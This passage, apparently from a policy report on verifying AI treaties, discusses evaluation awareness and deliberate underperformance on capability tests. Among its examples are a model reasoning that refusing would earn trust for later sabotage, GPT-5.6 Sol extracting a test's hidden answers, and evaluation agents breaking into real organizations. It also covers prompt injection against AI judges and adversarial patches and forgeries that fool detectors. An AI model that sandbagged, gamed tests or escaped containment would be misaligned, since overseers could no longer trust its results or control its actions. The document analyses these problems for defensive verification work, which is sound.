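|---|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Kept |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Broken |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range | Broken |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Each rule has a reasonable argument behind it. METR counts cheating as a failure because a model that cheats has not done the task as instructed. But breaking into a grading system also takes skill, and the parties to a treaty on dangerous abilities might care more about that skill than about the original task. Excluding attempts that involve cheating avoids this question but leaves no data for several of the long tasks.

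If a treaty did not specify the rule, each state could choose the one that suited it after seeing the results. Specifying the rule would still not settle every case. The interval under METR's standard rule, for example, runs from 5 to 40 hours, which includes the 24-hour limit. An inspectorate that required the whole interval to fall on one side of the limit could not have reached a verdict under either of the first two rules.

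METR still judged that the model's abilities were not far beyond its competitors', based on the general trend and on other test scores that OpenAI supplied. A treaty inspectorate could hardly find a state compliant based on scores that the state itself provided.

### Models that recognize a test

Many capable models can recognize when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and may then behave more cautiously. In the trial by Treutlein and colleagues, one saboteur received an unauthorized order and considered in its written reasoning whether the situation was a trap. It noted that refusing might earn it trust and more freedom for real sabotage later, and then refused.

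For Petri 2.0, Anthropic tried to make the tests look more like ordinary use. Staff rewrote implausible instructions, and a classifier checked each of the auditor's messages and sent back any that seemed unrealistic to be rewritten. Together, the two measures reduced evaluation awareness in Claude models by a median of 47%. Anthropic could count only cases in which the model stated its suspicion, so the effect on unstated awareness is unknown. The added realism also caused some models to miss the opportunity to misbehave, so the test did not show how they would have responded to it. Anthropic later added a tool that runs the tests with the instructions and software of the model's real deployment.

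Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, makes a test that finds little misbehavior hard to interpret. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehavior was fairly obvious and that OpenAI had detected and reported it. If a later model showed much less misbehavior, METR could become more concerned, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks that determining whether this had happened would require deep access to the developer's internal systems, and that testing the finished model would not be enough.

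A limit on AI models' abilities gives a model or its owner a reason to aim for a low score on tests of those abilities. In 2025, OpenAI and the research group Apollo Research described a case in which OpenAI's o3 read that a high chemistry score would prevent its release, then deliberately gave wrong answers. The models in the 2026 peer-preservation study also made deliberate errors. An owner can also train a model to fail unless the prompt contains a password. Scher and Thiergart warn that it may be impossible to prove that a test has revealed the full ability of a sufficiently advanced system.

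One countermeasure is to train the suspect model a little more and see whether its behavior changes. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that training with a small, fixed set of examples can bring out hidden behavior even if the auditor doesn't know what triggers it. The method worked in controlled settings, but its developers have not yet compared it with other auditing methods. It also requires permission to modify a copy of the model, which is much more access than a chat window provides.

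Inspectors could also compare the score with evidence from outside the test. If a model that supposedly failed simple programming tasks was doing much of a country's software work, either the score was wrong or the inspectors had tested a different model. Scher and Thiergart think such use in the economy may be fairly easy to notice, but secret use in AI research or cyber operations would be harder to detect.

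### Keeping the test contained

Testing AI models for dangerous abilities can cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organizations during evaluations with faulty settings, some as early as April.

A model may also attack the test, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it extracted hidden answers in METR's evaluation. A treaty facility would need to keep the answers and grading software on machines the model cannot reach. It would also need to be completely disconnected from the internet, because a configuration error can disable a partial barrier. The evaluation agent would need the same restrictions as the model it tests, because it might also be able to break out.

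Isolation makes the test less realistic. The facility would have to simulate websites, companies and other users, and a model might notice the simulation and change its behavior. States would also have to agree beforehand on who is responsible if a model escapes. If one state's model attacked a third country from a jointly run facility, the owner and the inspectorate could dispute whether the model or the inspectorate's security was at fault.

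### Who tests models now, and with what authority

IAEA inspectors have access rights under agreements that states have signed, and the agency draws its own conclusions and reports them to its Board of Governors. Nobody who tests AI models today has comparable powers over a state or its AI developers.

METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result. But OpenAI could legally block any conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information, so METR advises readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. The same review terms applied to METR's earlier evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

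National AI institutes have more official standing. The American and British institutes jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in 2024. In 2025, institutes from a wider group of countries tested AI agents together in several languages, mainly to develop common methods. These exercises gave governments practice in agreeing on tasks and scores. But the governments involved were cooperating, and the institutes had no treaty right to demand an unreleased model or to declare a violation.

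Anthropic and OpenAI have also tested each other's leading public models. This had some of the reciprocity of arms control, since each company was both prover and verifier. But neither gained a right to inspect the other's private models, which would matter most under a treaty. Anthropic has transferred its auditing tool, Petri, to the nonprofit Meridian Labs so that people will see its results as neutral. Petri now has a more independent owner, but the auditor and judge models it uses can still come from the companies whose models it tests.

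In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. Anthropic committed to doing so, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI. Evaluators inside a company could observe training and internal use, which might give them the kind of access that METR considers necessary. This would be closer to resident inspection than any earlier arrangement for AI. But both pledges are voluntary, so the companies could later remove the evaluators. Another government could rely on the evaluators' findings only if they had a right to stay when the company objects and a duty to report to someone outside the company and its home state.

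## Designs for an AI verifier that discloses only a verdict

Evaluators stationed inside an AI company would learn much more than whether it complies with a treaty, so the company's government might refuse to admit them. Some researchers therefore propose that an AI system examine the secret data in a sealed environment and release only a verdict. A one-word verdict firmly limits what the other side can learn, but it also hides mistakes and manipulation. In one test, a prototype that answers in free text still leaked secrets in 1% to 3% of its answers under attack.

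### The transparency-security trade-off

In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, explains that seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but that inspections created opportunities for spying. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

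The scholars Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman call this problem the transparency-security trade-off. An agreement has to reveal enough for each state to detect violations, but not so much that it shifts the balance of power. Satellites avoid it because states use them to watch each other anyway. The trade-off is most severe where inspectors have to enter a place that mixes banned and permitted work. A large data center, for example, may serve companies, scientists and the military. An inspector checking the size of one training run there could also learn how quickly the state can mobilize its chips and which sites do military work.

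*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman, 2021) argues that states accept intrusive monitoring more easily when they have "demonstrable control" over what the other side collects. A mounted camera offers a lot of control because both sides can agree on its resolution and line of sight. A human inspector offers less because the host can confiscate the inspector's notes but can't erase what the inspector remembers.

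Vaynman thinks AI does poorly by this standard. To show what its software extracts, the monitoring state might have to reveal how advanced its AI is, and it may not be able to explain the software at all. The host also can't tell which harmless-looking details the monitoring state's AI could combine with other data. She therefore expects AI to help states monitor each other from outside but to make agreements with intrusive monitoring harder to reach.

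Daley makes demonstrable control a design requirement, which he calls filterability. The monitoring system should separate evidence of compliance from all other information, and the inspected state should be able to verify what the system collected, kept and disclosed. Even a series of narrow attestations could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and the other side could store the attestations and analyze them later with better AI. Daley considers it unproven that any system can meet this requirement against a state. The most direct attempt to meet it is to disclose only a verdict.

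### How warhead inspectors would protect secrets

Engineers have worked on the same problem for nuclear warheads. The radiation from a warhead can show that it contains plutonium, but a detailed measurement also reveals its design. An information barrier puts the detector and a small computer in a closed box. The computer compares the measurement with agreed criteria and turns on a green or red light.

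The host worries that the box used to measure its warhead secretly stores or transmits the measurement, while the inspector worries that the host has rigged the box to show green every time. Both sides want to be the last to examine the box before use, but only one can be. They could instead build several identical boxes, choose one at random for the measurement and let the inspector take another apart. The inspector could not open the box that had measured a warhead, because it might still contain secret data.

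In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a zero-knowledge protocol that avoids recording the secret measurement in the first place. It compares the item under inspection with a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine:

1. The host calculates how many neutrons would pass through a genuine warhead and reach each detector.
2. It secretly preloads each detector with the difference between that number and an agreed total.
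3. It prepares two identical sets of detectors, and the inspector chooses at random which set goes behind the reference and which behind the item.
4. A neutron source irradiates both objects, and the inspector reads the totals.

Suppose the agreed total is 10,000 and a genuine warhead lets 3,000 neutrons through to one detector. The host preloads 7,000, so the inspector reads about 10,000 and learns nothing about the 3,000. If a fake let 3,400 through, the reading would be about 10,400, which is too high by four times the normal random variation of about 100. If the host preloaded one set of detectors to suit the fake, there would be a 50% chance of that set being placed behind the reference, where its totals would be wrong. Over five independent rounds, the chance of escaping detection falls to about 3%.

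The protocol shows only that two objects match, so the reference object has to be genuine. Comparing hashes, as described in the previous section, similarly shows whether two AI models match. But a treaty that bans dangerous abilities has no reference model. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that trained experts can check nuclear measurements against objective standards, while no current method of examining a neural network gives evidence that all AI experts would accept. The AI designs therefore rely on a judgment instead of a measurement.

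### Who supplies the model, the data and the question

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the jointly built EvaluationBot from the previous section would test one state's secret model and give the other state only the agreed result. Scher and Thiergart think such a system could verify complex properties without revealing secrets, but only if AI technology develops favorably.

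Another proposed design is the inference classifier, which resembles the filters companies use to detect abuse of their services. In a cross-border version, a filter approved by both states could screen requests to one state's models and alert the other state only to banned uses. The filter would have to process everything users typed, possibly including military requests, so a leak could be very damaging.

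*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) describes a more general design, the Trusted Capable Model Environment. The parties agree on a model, a prompt and limits on the inputs and outputs. In the simplest example, two people want to know who is richer without revealing how much they have. Each enters their wealth as a 32-bit number, and the model can answer only "first" or "second". Under a treaty, the input could be a laboratory's training records, and the possible answers could be "compliant" and "not compliant".

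The environment must also retain nothing between uses. The Google team imagines an open model built into a chip. The parties would compare an X-ray of the chip with its blueprint, put it in a cage that blocks radio signals, and switch it off to erase its memory. This setup would closely resemble an information barrier for warheads.

A more practical version would run in a trusted execution environment, possibly operated by a neutral host. Shumailov and colleagues warn that the protected modes of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips do not keep data in the chip's memory confidential or guarantee that it is erased. Operators might have to isolate the machines and cut the power between uses. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that trusted execution environments are currently better suited to limited checks on a single chip than to attesting a full training run.

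Attestable audits are less ambitious because they don't need an AI judge. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) explains that these audits run a fixed set of safety tests in a trusted execution environment. The hardware then attests which tests were run on which model and that nobody changed the results. This would fill a gap described in *Silent Updates* (2026), which examined nine AI providers and found that outsiders generally could not verify that the model a provider had evaluated was the one it was serving to customers.

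| Design | AI judge | Secret data | Hardware | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvaluationBot | Built jointly by the states | One state's model | Chips or a site that both trust | Agreed by both |
| Cross-border inference classifier | Filter approved by both states | Requests to one state's models | That state's data centers | Agreed list of banned uses |
| Trusted Capable Model Environment | Chosen by all parties | Supplied by each party | Neutral host or trusted execution environment | Prompt agreed by all |
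| Trusted model environment | Open model with added protection | Documents from one or more parties | Untrusted server with protected chips | Usually set by the other parties |
| Attestable audit | None needed | Developer's model and possibly the tests | Server with protected chips | Tests chosen by the auditor |

### Leakage from a working prototype

In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, Duddu and He (2026) built and tested the design in the fourth row. The parties send encrypted data to a protected part of a server, where a language model answers questions about it. Duddu and He trained the model to resist attempts to make it repeat secrets, and a second model checks each answer and rewrites any that seems to reveal one. The hardware signs hashes of the model, the inputs and the output, so the parties can later confirm what ran.

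In one test, the model answered questions about a private document. The attacker knew which words were secret and wrote questions to draw them out. The table shows how often answers revealed a secret, either word for word or in paraphrase, and how closely normal answers matched the correct ones on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Leaks under attack, unprotected | Leaks under attack, protected | Answer score, unprotected | Answer score, protected |
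|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 100% | 3% | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 1% | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 59% | 2% | 0.73 | 0.71 |

The protection therefore reduced accuracy only slightly on this task. It reduced accuracy more when the models had to find what several private collections had in common, with Gemma's score falling from 0.78 to 0.64. Answers took about 2 to 3 seconds without protection, 11 to 12 seconds with the check, and about 40 seconds if the second model had to rewrite them. Signing the hashes added at most 0.2% to the computing time.

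A 3% leak rate is low for a single question, but not for an inspectorate that can keep asking. If each attack had an independent 3% chance of success, 100 attacks would have a 95% chance of extracting at least one secret. The true rate may also be higher. Duddu and He used software to mark names, places, dates, email addresses and phone numbers as secrets, and the test did not count leaks of anything the software missed. A laboratory's most valuable secret might be a new training method, which such software would not recognize.

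*Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) distinguishes finding a prompt that leaks from certifying that every prompt in a declared set stays within a leakage limit. Duddu and He's tests can do only the first, and running more attacks would not change that.

The prototype also shows that information can leak through the pattern of records a computer fetches, as well as through its answer. When the computer fetched only the relevant records, an observer could identify one from this pattern alone 63% of the time. Duddu and He reduced this to 5% by having the model read the whole database for every question, which becomes impractical above about 100,000 records. They assumed that everyone trusts the chipmakers, and they did not test most side channels, such as clues from a chip's power use. Intel and Nvidia made the protected chips, so under an agreement between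 the United States and China, the Chinese government would have to trust keys controlled by American companies.

### How many bits a verdict can carry

Limiting the output gives a firmer guarantee than training a model to keep secrets. If an answer can take K different values, T answers can reveal at most

T × log₂ K bits

about the secret data, however cleverly the other side chooses its questions. A yes-or-no verdict has two possible values, so it carries at most one bit. For a verifier that reports once a month, the limits are:

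| Output | Limit per report | Limit per year |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 bit | 12 bits |
| "Compliant" or one of 50 listed violations | 5.7 bits | 68 bits |
| Score from 0 to 255 | 8 bits | 96 bits |
| Explanation of 500 words | About 10,000 bits | About 120,000 bits |

The last row assumes 650 tokens, each with 50,000 possibilities. Ordinary English carries much less information because it is predictable, but a model with a backdoor could hide secrets in its choice of words.

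These limits protect large secrets very well. A model with a trillion parameters stored at 8 bits each contains 8 trillion bits, so nobody could reconstruct it from monthly scores. Small secrets are more exposed. Someone who learned 96 bits of a 128-bit encryption key would have only about 4 billion possibilities left, and a computer could try them all quickly.

A yes-or-no verdict reveals at most one bit of information, and less if the other side already expects the result. If the other side was already 99% sure that a state was complying, the verdict would give it only 0.08 bits on average. But even one bit can be valuable if it confirms something a spy already suspects.

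The limit applies only if the verifier reveals nothing except the verdict. If the answer could arrive at any second within an hour, its timing could carry almost 12 more bits. Error messages and refusals also count as answers. Duddu and He prevented one such leak by making every response take the same number of steps. A treaty verifier could release its verdict at a fixed time each month.

### Questions that extract a secret piece by piece

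Suppose the other side knows that a training run used between 10^25 and 10^27 operations and is allowed to ask whether the run exceeded any number it chooses. Each answer can halve the remaining range on a logarithmic scale. After seven answers, the range is 128 times narrower on that scale, so together they reveal the size of the run to within about 4%, even though each question looks like a routine compliance check.

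Subtraction can also reveal one site's computing power. If a verifier reports the combined computing power of ten sites and then of nine of them, the difference is the computing power of the tenth.

The simplest remedy is to specify the questions in the treaty. Asking repeatedly whether the same run exceeded the same limit reveals nothing after the first answer. The states would still need a way to change the questions as AI develops, and each new question would reveal more. They could also limit how many questions each side may ask. Adding random errors to the verdicts would help much less. Reversing 5% of them would reduce the maximum information each verdict can reveal only from 1 bit to 0.71, and the verifier would wrongly flag 5% of compliant states.

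The inspected state can extract secrets as well. Bucknall and colleagues describe a "mutual privacy problem", in which the model's owner and the evaluator each need information that the other wants to keep private. For example, an evaluator has to hide its test questions so that developers can't train their models on them. But a developer who could submit many slightly different versions of a model might work out how to pass without seeing the questions. Limiting the number of submissions would protect the tests, just as limiting the number of questions protects the model.

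### What cryptographic proofs guarantee

A zero-knowledge proof can also be purely mathematical, with no physical objects. The prover convinces the verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else, and has almost no chance of convincing the verifier of a false one. The guarantee depends on mathematical assumptions rather than on trust in a chipmaker or in a model's ability to keep secrets. Related methods, such as secure multi-party computation, let several parties compute a result without showing each other their data.

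The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. One method that Duddu and He cite takes about five minutes to produce a single token with a language model of 7 billion parameters. At that rate, an investigation of 25,000 tokens, like those in *AuditBench*, would take almost three months. By comparison, a trusted execution environment slowed a model by less than 7% in earlier tests that Duddu and He cite. Researchers have produced zero-knowledge proofs for some language models, but Bicakci thinks these still require too much computation for models with tens of billions of parameters.

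Even with unlimited computing power, someone has to state exactly what to prove. A proof could show that a model scored below 70 on a given test, because a program can calculate the score. There is no formula for whether a model gives "meaningful help" with a biological weapon. The states could ask an agreed AI judge and prove that it answered "no", but not that the answer was right. Shumailov and colleagues accept that their design has weaker guarantees than cryptography, partly because language is often too imprecise to turn into a mathematical function.

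In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) prove a more fundamental limit: no method can verify in zero knowledge every check that depends on an outside source, such as a doctor's opinion or a laboratory experiment. This holds even if the verifier may work much longer than the original check took.

Chiesa and colleagues give the example of a company that wants to convince a buyer that it has a secret molecule that passes every laboratory test. A simplified version of the proof uses a table with a row for each possible molecule and a column for each test. The company claims that some row contains only passes. It could invent the results, so the buyer has to check some of them with the real laboratory. But to order a test, the buyer has to name the secret molecule. Chiesa and colleagues show that, for randomly generated test results, any protocol that reliably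 rejects false claims gives the buyer a substantial chance of learning the secret. The result also covers debate, in which two AI systems argue before a judge.

The theorem leaves zero-knowledge proofs possible for some treaty questions. An agreed AI judge with known weights is an ordinary program, so its output can in principle be proved this way. The theorem's limit matters when the verdict depends on human experts or experiments, such as tests of whether a model's laboratory instructions work.

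Chiesa and colleagues also offer a way around the limit. If the laboratory signs each result with a digital key, the prover can use the signed results in a zero-knowledge proof without showing them to the verifier. The laboratory still sees the secret, and both sides have to trust it to sign only genuine results. Two rival states would therefore need to agree on a laboratory that neither could bribe or infiltrate.

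### Instructions hidden in the evidence

An AI judge reads material prepared by the inspected state, which could hide an instruction in a training record, such as an order to report compliance. This attack is called prompt injection. A model under test could also produce answers meant to influence the judge. The attack has to change only a one-word verdict, and the other state cannot read the evidence to detect it.

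Bicakci designed defenses for a funding agency that uses AI to score grant proposals. Applicants there have a similar reason to manipulate the score. The system records a hash of the original file, then removes invisible text, hidden comments and unusual characters. It flags phrases that look like instructions and attaches a report of what it found. It also records a hash of the cleaned version, so an auditor can check what the model received.

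These steps would catch crude attacks, but Bicakci acknowledges that prompt injection remains an open problem. A visible paragraph could mislead the judge without containing an obvious instruction. Attestation would not help, because the hardware would correctly certify that the approved model had read the unaltered file. If the judge is an open model, the inspected state can also test attacks on its own copy. States could reduce the risk by accepting only numbers in a fixed format, though a check that needs only those numbers would probably not need an AI judge.

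### Appealing a verdict without reasons

A state that receives the verdict "not compliant" will want to know why, and any useful explanation reveals more than the verdict. Without a reason, an innocent state has nothing specific to rebut, and the accusing state has no evidence to show its allies. Suppose a verifier with a false-alarm rate of 1% checked 20 models every month. If every model complied, its 240 verdicts a year would include 2.4 false accusations on average.

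In Bicakci's design, an independent auditor handles appeals. The auditor receives a signed record that links the original file, the cleaned version, the model and scoring rules, and the result. The auditor can use this record to check whether someone used the wrong model or altered the output, but not whether the judgment was fair or correct. Rerunning the same model would probably repeat any mistake. The agency would therefore leave the final decision to a human panel.

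A treaty could provide for appeals in stages. First, a different AI judge approved by both states could examine the same data, though it might share the original judge's errors. If the dispute continued, the verifier could name the rule that the state had supposedly broken, which would disclose about six bits of information if there were 50 rules. A small panel could then inspect the evidence under strict secrecy.

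An innocent state might have to reveal secrets at this last stage to clear its name, and a rival could raise doubts just to force that disclosure. Daley points out that even a well-designed zero-knowledge protocol cannot settle who should judge ambiguous evidence. The states would have to agree on the panel before the verifier issued its first verdict, while neither knew which would need to appeal.

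## Tests of camouflage, decoys and forged data against machine monitoring

Besides hiding instructions in documents, an inspected state can mislead a verifier by disguising the site that a satellite photographs or by forging the photograph. In computer trials, specially designed patterns nearly stopped detectors from finding vehicles, but printed versions were much less effective outdoors. Software can recognize AI-generated satellite images from a known generator, but this is little evidence that it would catch a forger who uses another generator or alters a single building.

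### Four kinds of deception

| Threat | Example | What it requires | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding a real object | A cover over a missile, or a pattern that a detector misreads | Physical work at the site | Missed violation |
| Showing a false object | A dummy missile | Physical work at the site | False alarm or wrong count |
| Altering data on the way to the analyst | A building erased from an image | Access to files or networks | Either |
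| Corrupting training data | Planted or mislabeled images | Access to the training files, or control over what they show | The same mistake at every similar site |

Decoys used to be physical objects, such as dummy tanks and mock airbases. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) points out that a forger can now generate pictures of military equipment without building anything, and might slip synthetic images into an opponent's supply of satellite images.

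Kimpson's power-monitoring experiment, described earlier, shows that a deceiver may need little corrupted data, since 90 seconds of it made his detector miss one disguise. Image models are also vulnerable because a state decides how its declared plants look, and so influences what a model trained on them learns.

### Patterns designed to fool a detector

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model err. In tests on overhead images, the alteration is usually a colored patch on or near a vehicle. Software adjusts the patch's colors until the detector's confidence falls. This is easiest when the attacker has a copy of the detector.

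Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, and Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, both pasted patches into images digitally. The table gives the detectors' mean average precision, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Digital test | No patch | Random pattern | Designed pattern |
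|---|---|---|---|
| Hartnett and colleagues, cars | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| Hartnett and colleagues, military vehicle | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| Woo and Lee, cars | 0.56 | 0.20 to 0.40 | 0.04 to 0.11 |

The random patterns show that part of the damage can come from simply covering or cluttering the scene. The rest comes from the design.

Hartnett and colleagues then printed patches up to 1.2 meters square, put them on a Jeep or on the ground in the California desert, and filmed them from a drone, mostly at about 120 meters. They ran four versions of the detector on the footage, testing each patch against the version it was designed for and the three others. They found no frame in which a patch worked as intended, probably because the printed patches were too small. One of the digital patches would have measured 48 meters across on the ground, 40 times the width of the printed one, and in a digital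 example, changing a patch's size by about a tenth was enough to cancel the effect.

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) had more success in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*. They photographed three cars from a tenth-floor balcony and from a drone at 60 meters. Printed patches cut the detector's average confidence by 25% to 80%, depending on the car, the light and the design. The design that worked best in computer tests did worse outdoors. An analyst can still catch some cars detected with lower confidence by lowering the alarm threshold and accepting more false alarms. The field results in Woo and Lee are Du and colleagues' measurements, so the two papers report only one field trial.

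The two field trials differed in how much the attacker knew. Du and colleagues designed their patches with images of the street and car park where they later tested them, while the desert team used images from elsewhere. A state hiding its own site could photograph it freely, though it might not have a copy of the detector.

### Viewing angle, height and unfamiliar models

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, simulated a two-meter decal on vehicle roofs, using only colors their printer could reproduce. They designed it to fool one object detector and one segmentation model, which labels every pixel, and also tested it on other models. Against the segmentation model it was designed to fool, the decal succeeded in 29% of cases from almost directly overhead and in none at angles beyond 60 degrees. In overhead views,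 success fell from 69% at heights of 19 to 30 meters to 4% at 50 to 63 meters. Time of day mattered less, with success between 11% and 17%.

*ALLUDE* (2026), a simulation of driving scenes, also found that distance mattered more than weather. Attacks succeeded in 65% of cases close up and 45% farther away, with no difference across nine kinds of weather. Bad weather can still make detection harder when a state does nothing to evade it. In Woo and Lee's digital tests, simulated weather alone cut the detector's score from 0.56 to 0.34.

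The effect on models not used to design the decal varied widely. Shrestha and colleagues subtracted the effect of a control decal of the same size. The remaining effect reached 60 percentage points in one segmentation condition but never exceeded 2.6 points for any object detector, including the one they had designed the decal against. An attack may therefore appear successful mostly because there is an object on the roof.

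A pattern is less effective when it has to work in many images. Without printing limits, a pattern the team designed for one image removed 47% of the vehicle's pixels outside the area it covered, while a pattern designed for all vehicles, heights and positions removed 6.5%. A covert site would need a pattern that works in many images, because satellites photograph it in different seasons and from different angles.

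These weak results don't prove that detectors are safe. One detector at first seemed immune, with an attack success rate of 0.5%, but the rate rose to 5.9% after the team fixed a fault in its own attack software. The team also tested printed decals on two model cars and detected no effect. That trial could not rule out a success rate as high as 13%, so the 12% predicted by the simulation remains possible.

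None of these field trials used a satellite or a building. In a satellite image with 30-centimeter pixels, the roof patch that Du and colleagues used would cover about 4 by 3 pixels, too few for a detailed pattern. A factory roof 100 meters long would span more than 300 pixels, which is enough for one, but a person looking at the image would probably wonder about the paint. A state that wants to break a treaty would probably do better to use an ordinary shed, or the reused factories and underground halls discussed earlier, because these hide a missile from both people and any optical detector.

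### Decoys

A decoy can help a cheating state even if inspectors soon recognize it. In the opening section's example, about 105 sites raised an alarm and fewer than 5 were real violations. If the state added 100 dummy sites that always triggered the detector, the share of alarms that were real violations would fall from 4.5% to 2.3%. Inspectors would spend half their visits on empty sheds, and the state could cite every wasted visit as proof that the detector was unreliable. But a cluster of dummies attracts attention to the area, and the state has to explain why they are there.

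### Forged satellite images

Governments altered overhead images long before generative AI. Parada and colleagues cite a Swedish state agency that edited aerial photographs to cover a government organization's headquarters with trees and fields. They warn that a state could now use AI to hide its own activities or make another state look guilty.

Software recognizes some of these forgeries easily. In a test for *TerraDiT* (2026), very small neural networks distinguished real satellite images from those made by SDXL, a widely used image generator, with 93% to 99% accuracy. But each network had been trained on images from that same generator. The detector in *Deepfake Geography* (2025) was trained on two collections, one with more than a million images and one that simulates military deception. Both collections came from an older type of generator, so the detector might miss forgeries made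 with a newer one.

Research on ordinary photographs gives reason for caution about detectors of AI-generated images. *Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?* (2025) notes that some detectors have reported accuracies above 95%, and introduces a harder test with unknown sources and degraded images. *AI-GenBench* (2025) identifies images from unfamiliar generators as the main challenge.

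A forger could also hide a building by altering only part of an image. In *Towards a satellite image manipulation and deepfake localization benchmark dataset*, Arndt, Varshney and colleagues (2026) found that existing datasets could not be used to measure whether a detector finds the altered area. Their prototype dataset has 30 authentic images and 30 with pasted or AI-generated alterations. It is a useful start, but a detector that raised no false alarms on 30 authentic images could still have a false-alarm rate of nearly 10%.

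Even a false-positive rate of 5% would be a burden. If one of the IAEA's 1,768 satellite images from 2023 had been forged, a detector with that rate would have flagged about 88 genuine images as well.

### Planted documents and false confirmation

An inspectorate also reads papers, news and social media, where people can plant forgeries without access to anyone's files. *AEGIS* (2026) provides a test for AI-generated figures in scientific papers, with forgeries modeled on real retraction cases. A forged paper could make an innocent institute appear to work on enrichment. It could also help hide a covert program by filling the gap left when scientists stop publishing.

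In *Evidence Poisoning*, an essay on open-source investigation, Dekens describes how copies of one false claim can look like separate reports that confirm each other. Accounts repost a screenshot, a website turns it into an article, and an AI system summarizes the article as "online reports".

An analyst who treats copied or forged reports as independent evidence could badly overestimate the chance of a violation. Suppose 5 in 10,000 sites are covert, and a genuine report multiplies the odds of a violation by 16, as in the trade-data example. One report raises the probability from 0.05% to 0.8%, and three independent reports would raise it to 67%. If all three are copies of one report, the correct figure is still 0.8%. If that report is a forgery, it should not count at all, and the probability stays at 0.05%.

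Real pictures can mislead too. Dekens points out that an old video with a false date passes many basic checks because nothing in it is synthetic. Similarly, a real photo of an enrichment plant with a caption that names the wrong country would pass any test for AI generation.

Some IAEA investigations of undeclared activities began with outside tips, so the agency has reason to take them seriously. Parada and colleagues explain that it does not accept them at face value. It checks them with methods that range from its own safeguards data to "google searches and common sense", a phrase from a memoir by its former head Mohamed ElBaradei. But a web search is a weak check on material planted for searchers to find. Dekens recommends tracing every claim to its origin and verifying the person who made it.

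### How much the defenses help

Radar responds to shape and material rather than printed colors, but *Advances in Anti-Deception Jamming Strategies for Radar Systems* (2025) describes decoys that copy an object's radar signature. The attack studies above used only optical images, so they do not show how much adding radar would help.

**Unpredictable imaging times.** A state that knows the imaging schedule can hide a covert activity from every picture. If the activity is visible outdoors 2% of the time, a monitor that takes 200 pictures a year at random times has a 98% chance of catching it at least once. Satellite orbits are predictable, though, so random timing works only if satellites pass too often for the state to stop work each time.

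A camera or satellite can sign a hash of each image with a secret key, and a chip could do the same for an AI model. Changing even one pixel breaks the match between the image and its signed hash, according to a Poynter article on authenticating media. So does cropping or sharpening, which means the record has to include every legitimate edit. Signing protects images on their way to the analyst far more reliably than a forgery detector could. It doesn't protect against decoys, because a photograph of a dummy missile still carries a valid signature. Whoever controls the key could also sign a forgery.

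**Human review.** People can dismiss a decoy that the software flagged, but they may never look at a site that it missed. Random checks would help a little. If all five covert sites in the opening example escaped the detector, a random check of 1,000 of the 9,900 unflagged sites would have a 41% chance of including at least one, and the reviewer would still have to recognize it. People are not necessarily better than software at spotting deception. In a war game described in *Predicting Enemy's Actions Improves Commander Decision-Making* (2016), software identified four of nine feints and human staff identified three, too small a difference to favor either.

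Woo and Lee suggest training detectors on realistic patches and comparing successive video frames, but they tested neither defense. In the closest test, Rahman and Tajdari's classifier of chip activity still missed many new disguises after an update.

### Whether time favors the cheater or the monitor

Repeated imaging seems to favor the monitor, because a disguise has to work in every image for as long as the site exists. If a disguise failed in one image out of 200, and failures were independent, weekly images over five years would have a 73% chance of exposing the site. But failures may not be independent. A roof looks much the same from week to week, so a disguise that works in January may well work in February.

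Analysts also have to distinguish the revealing image from false alarms. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, weekly searches of 10,000 sites would produce about 26,000 false alarms in five years. Many would come from the same few factories, which analysts could clear once and then ignore, but a state could try to make its covert site resemble one of those factories.

Neither side gets much feedback. The monitor may never find out about a site it missed, so it cannot learn from the mistake. The inspected state does not know whether its disguise has worked or whether the other government has found the site and is quietly watching it. The state can practice on public detectors, but the tests above suggest that success against one model does not reliably predict success against another. Keeping the detector secret therefore helps the monitor, though it also gives the inspected state less reason to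 trust an accusation.

### Treaty bans on concealment

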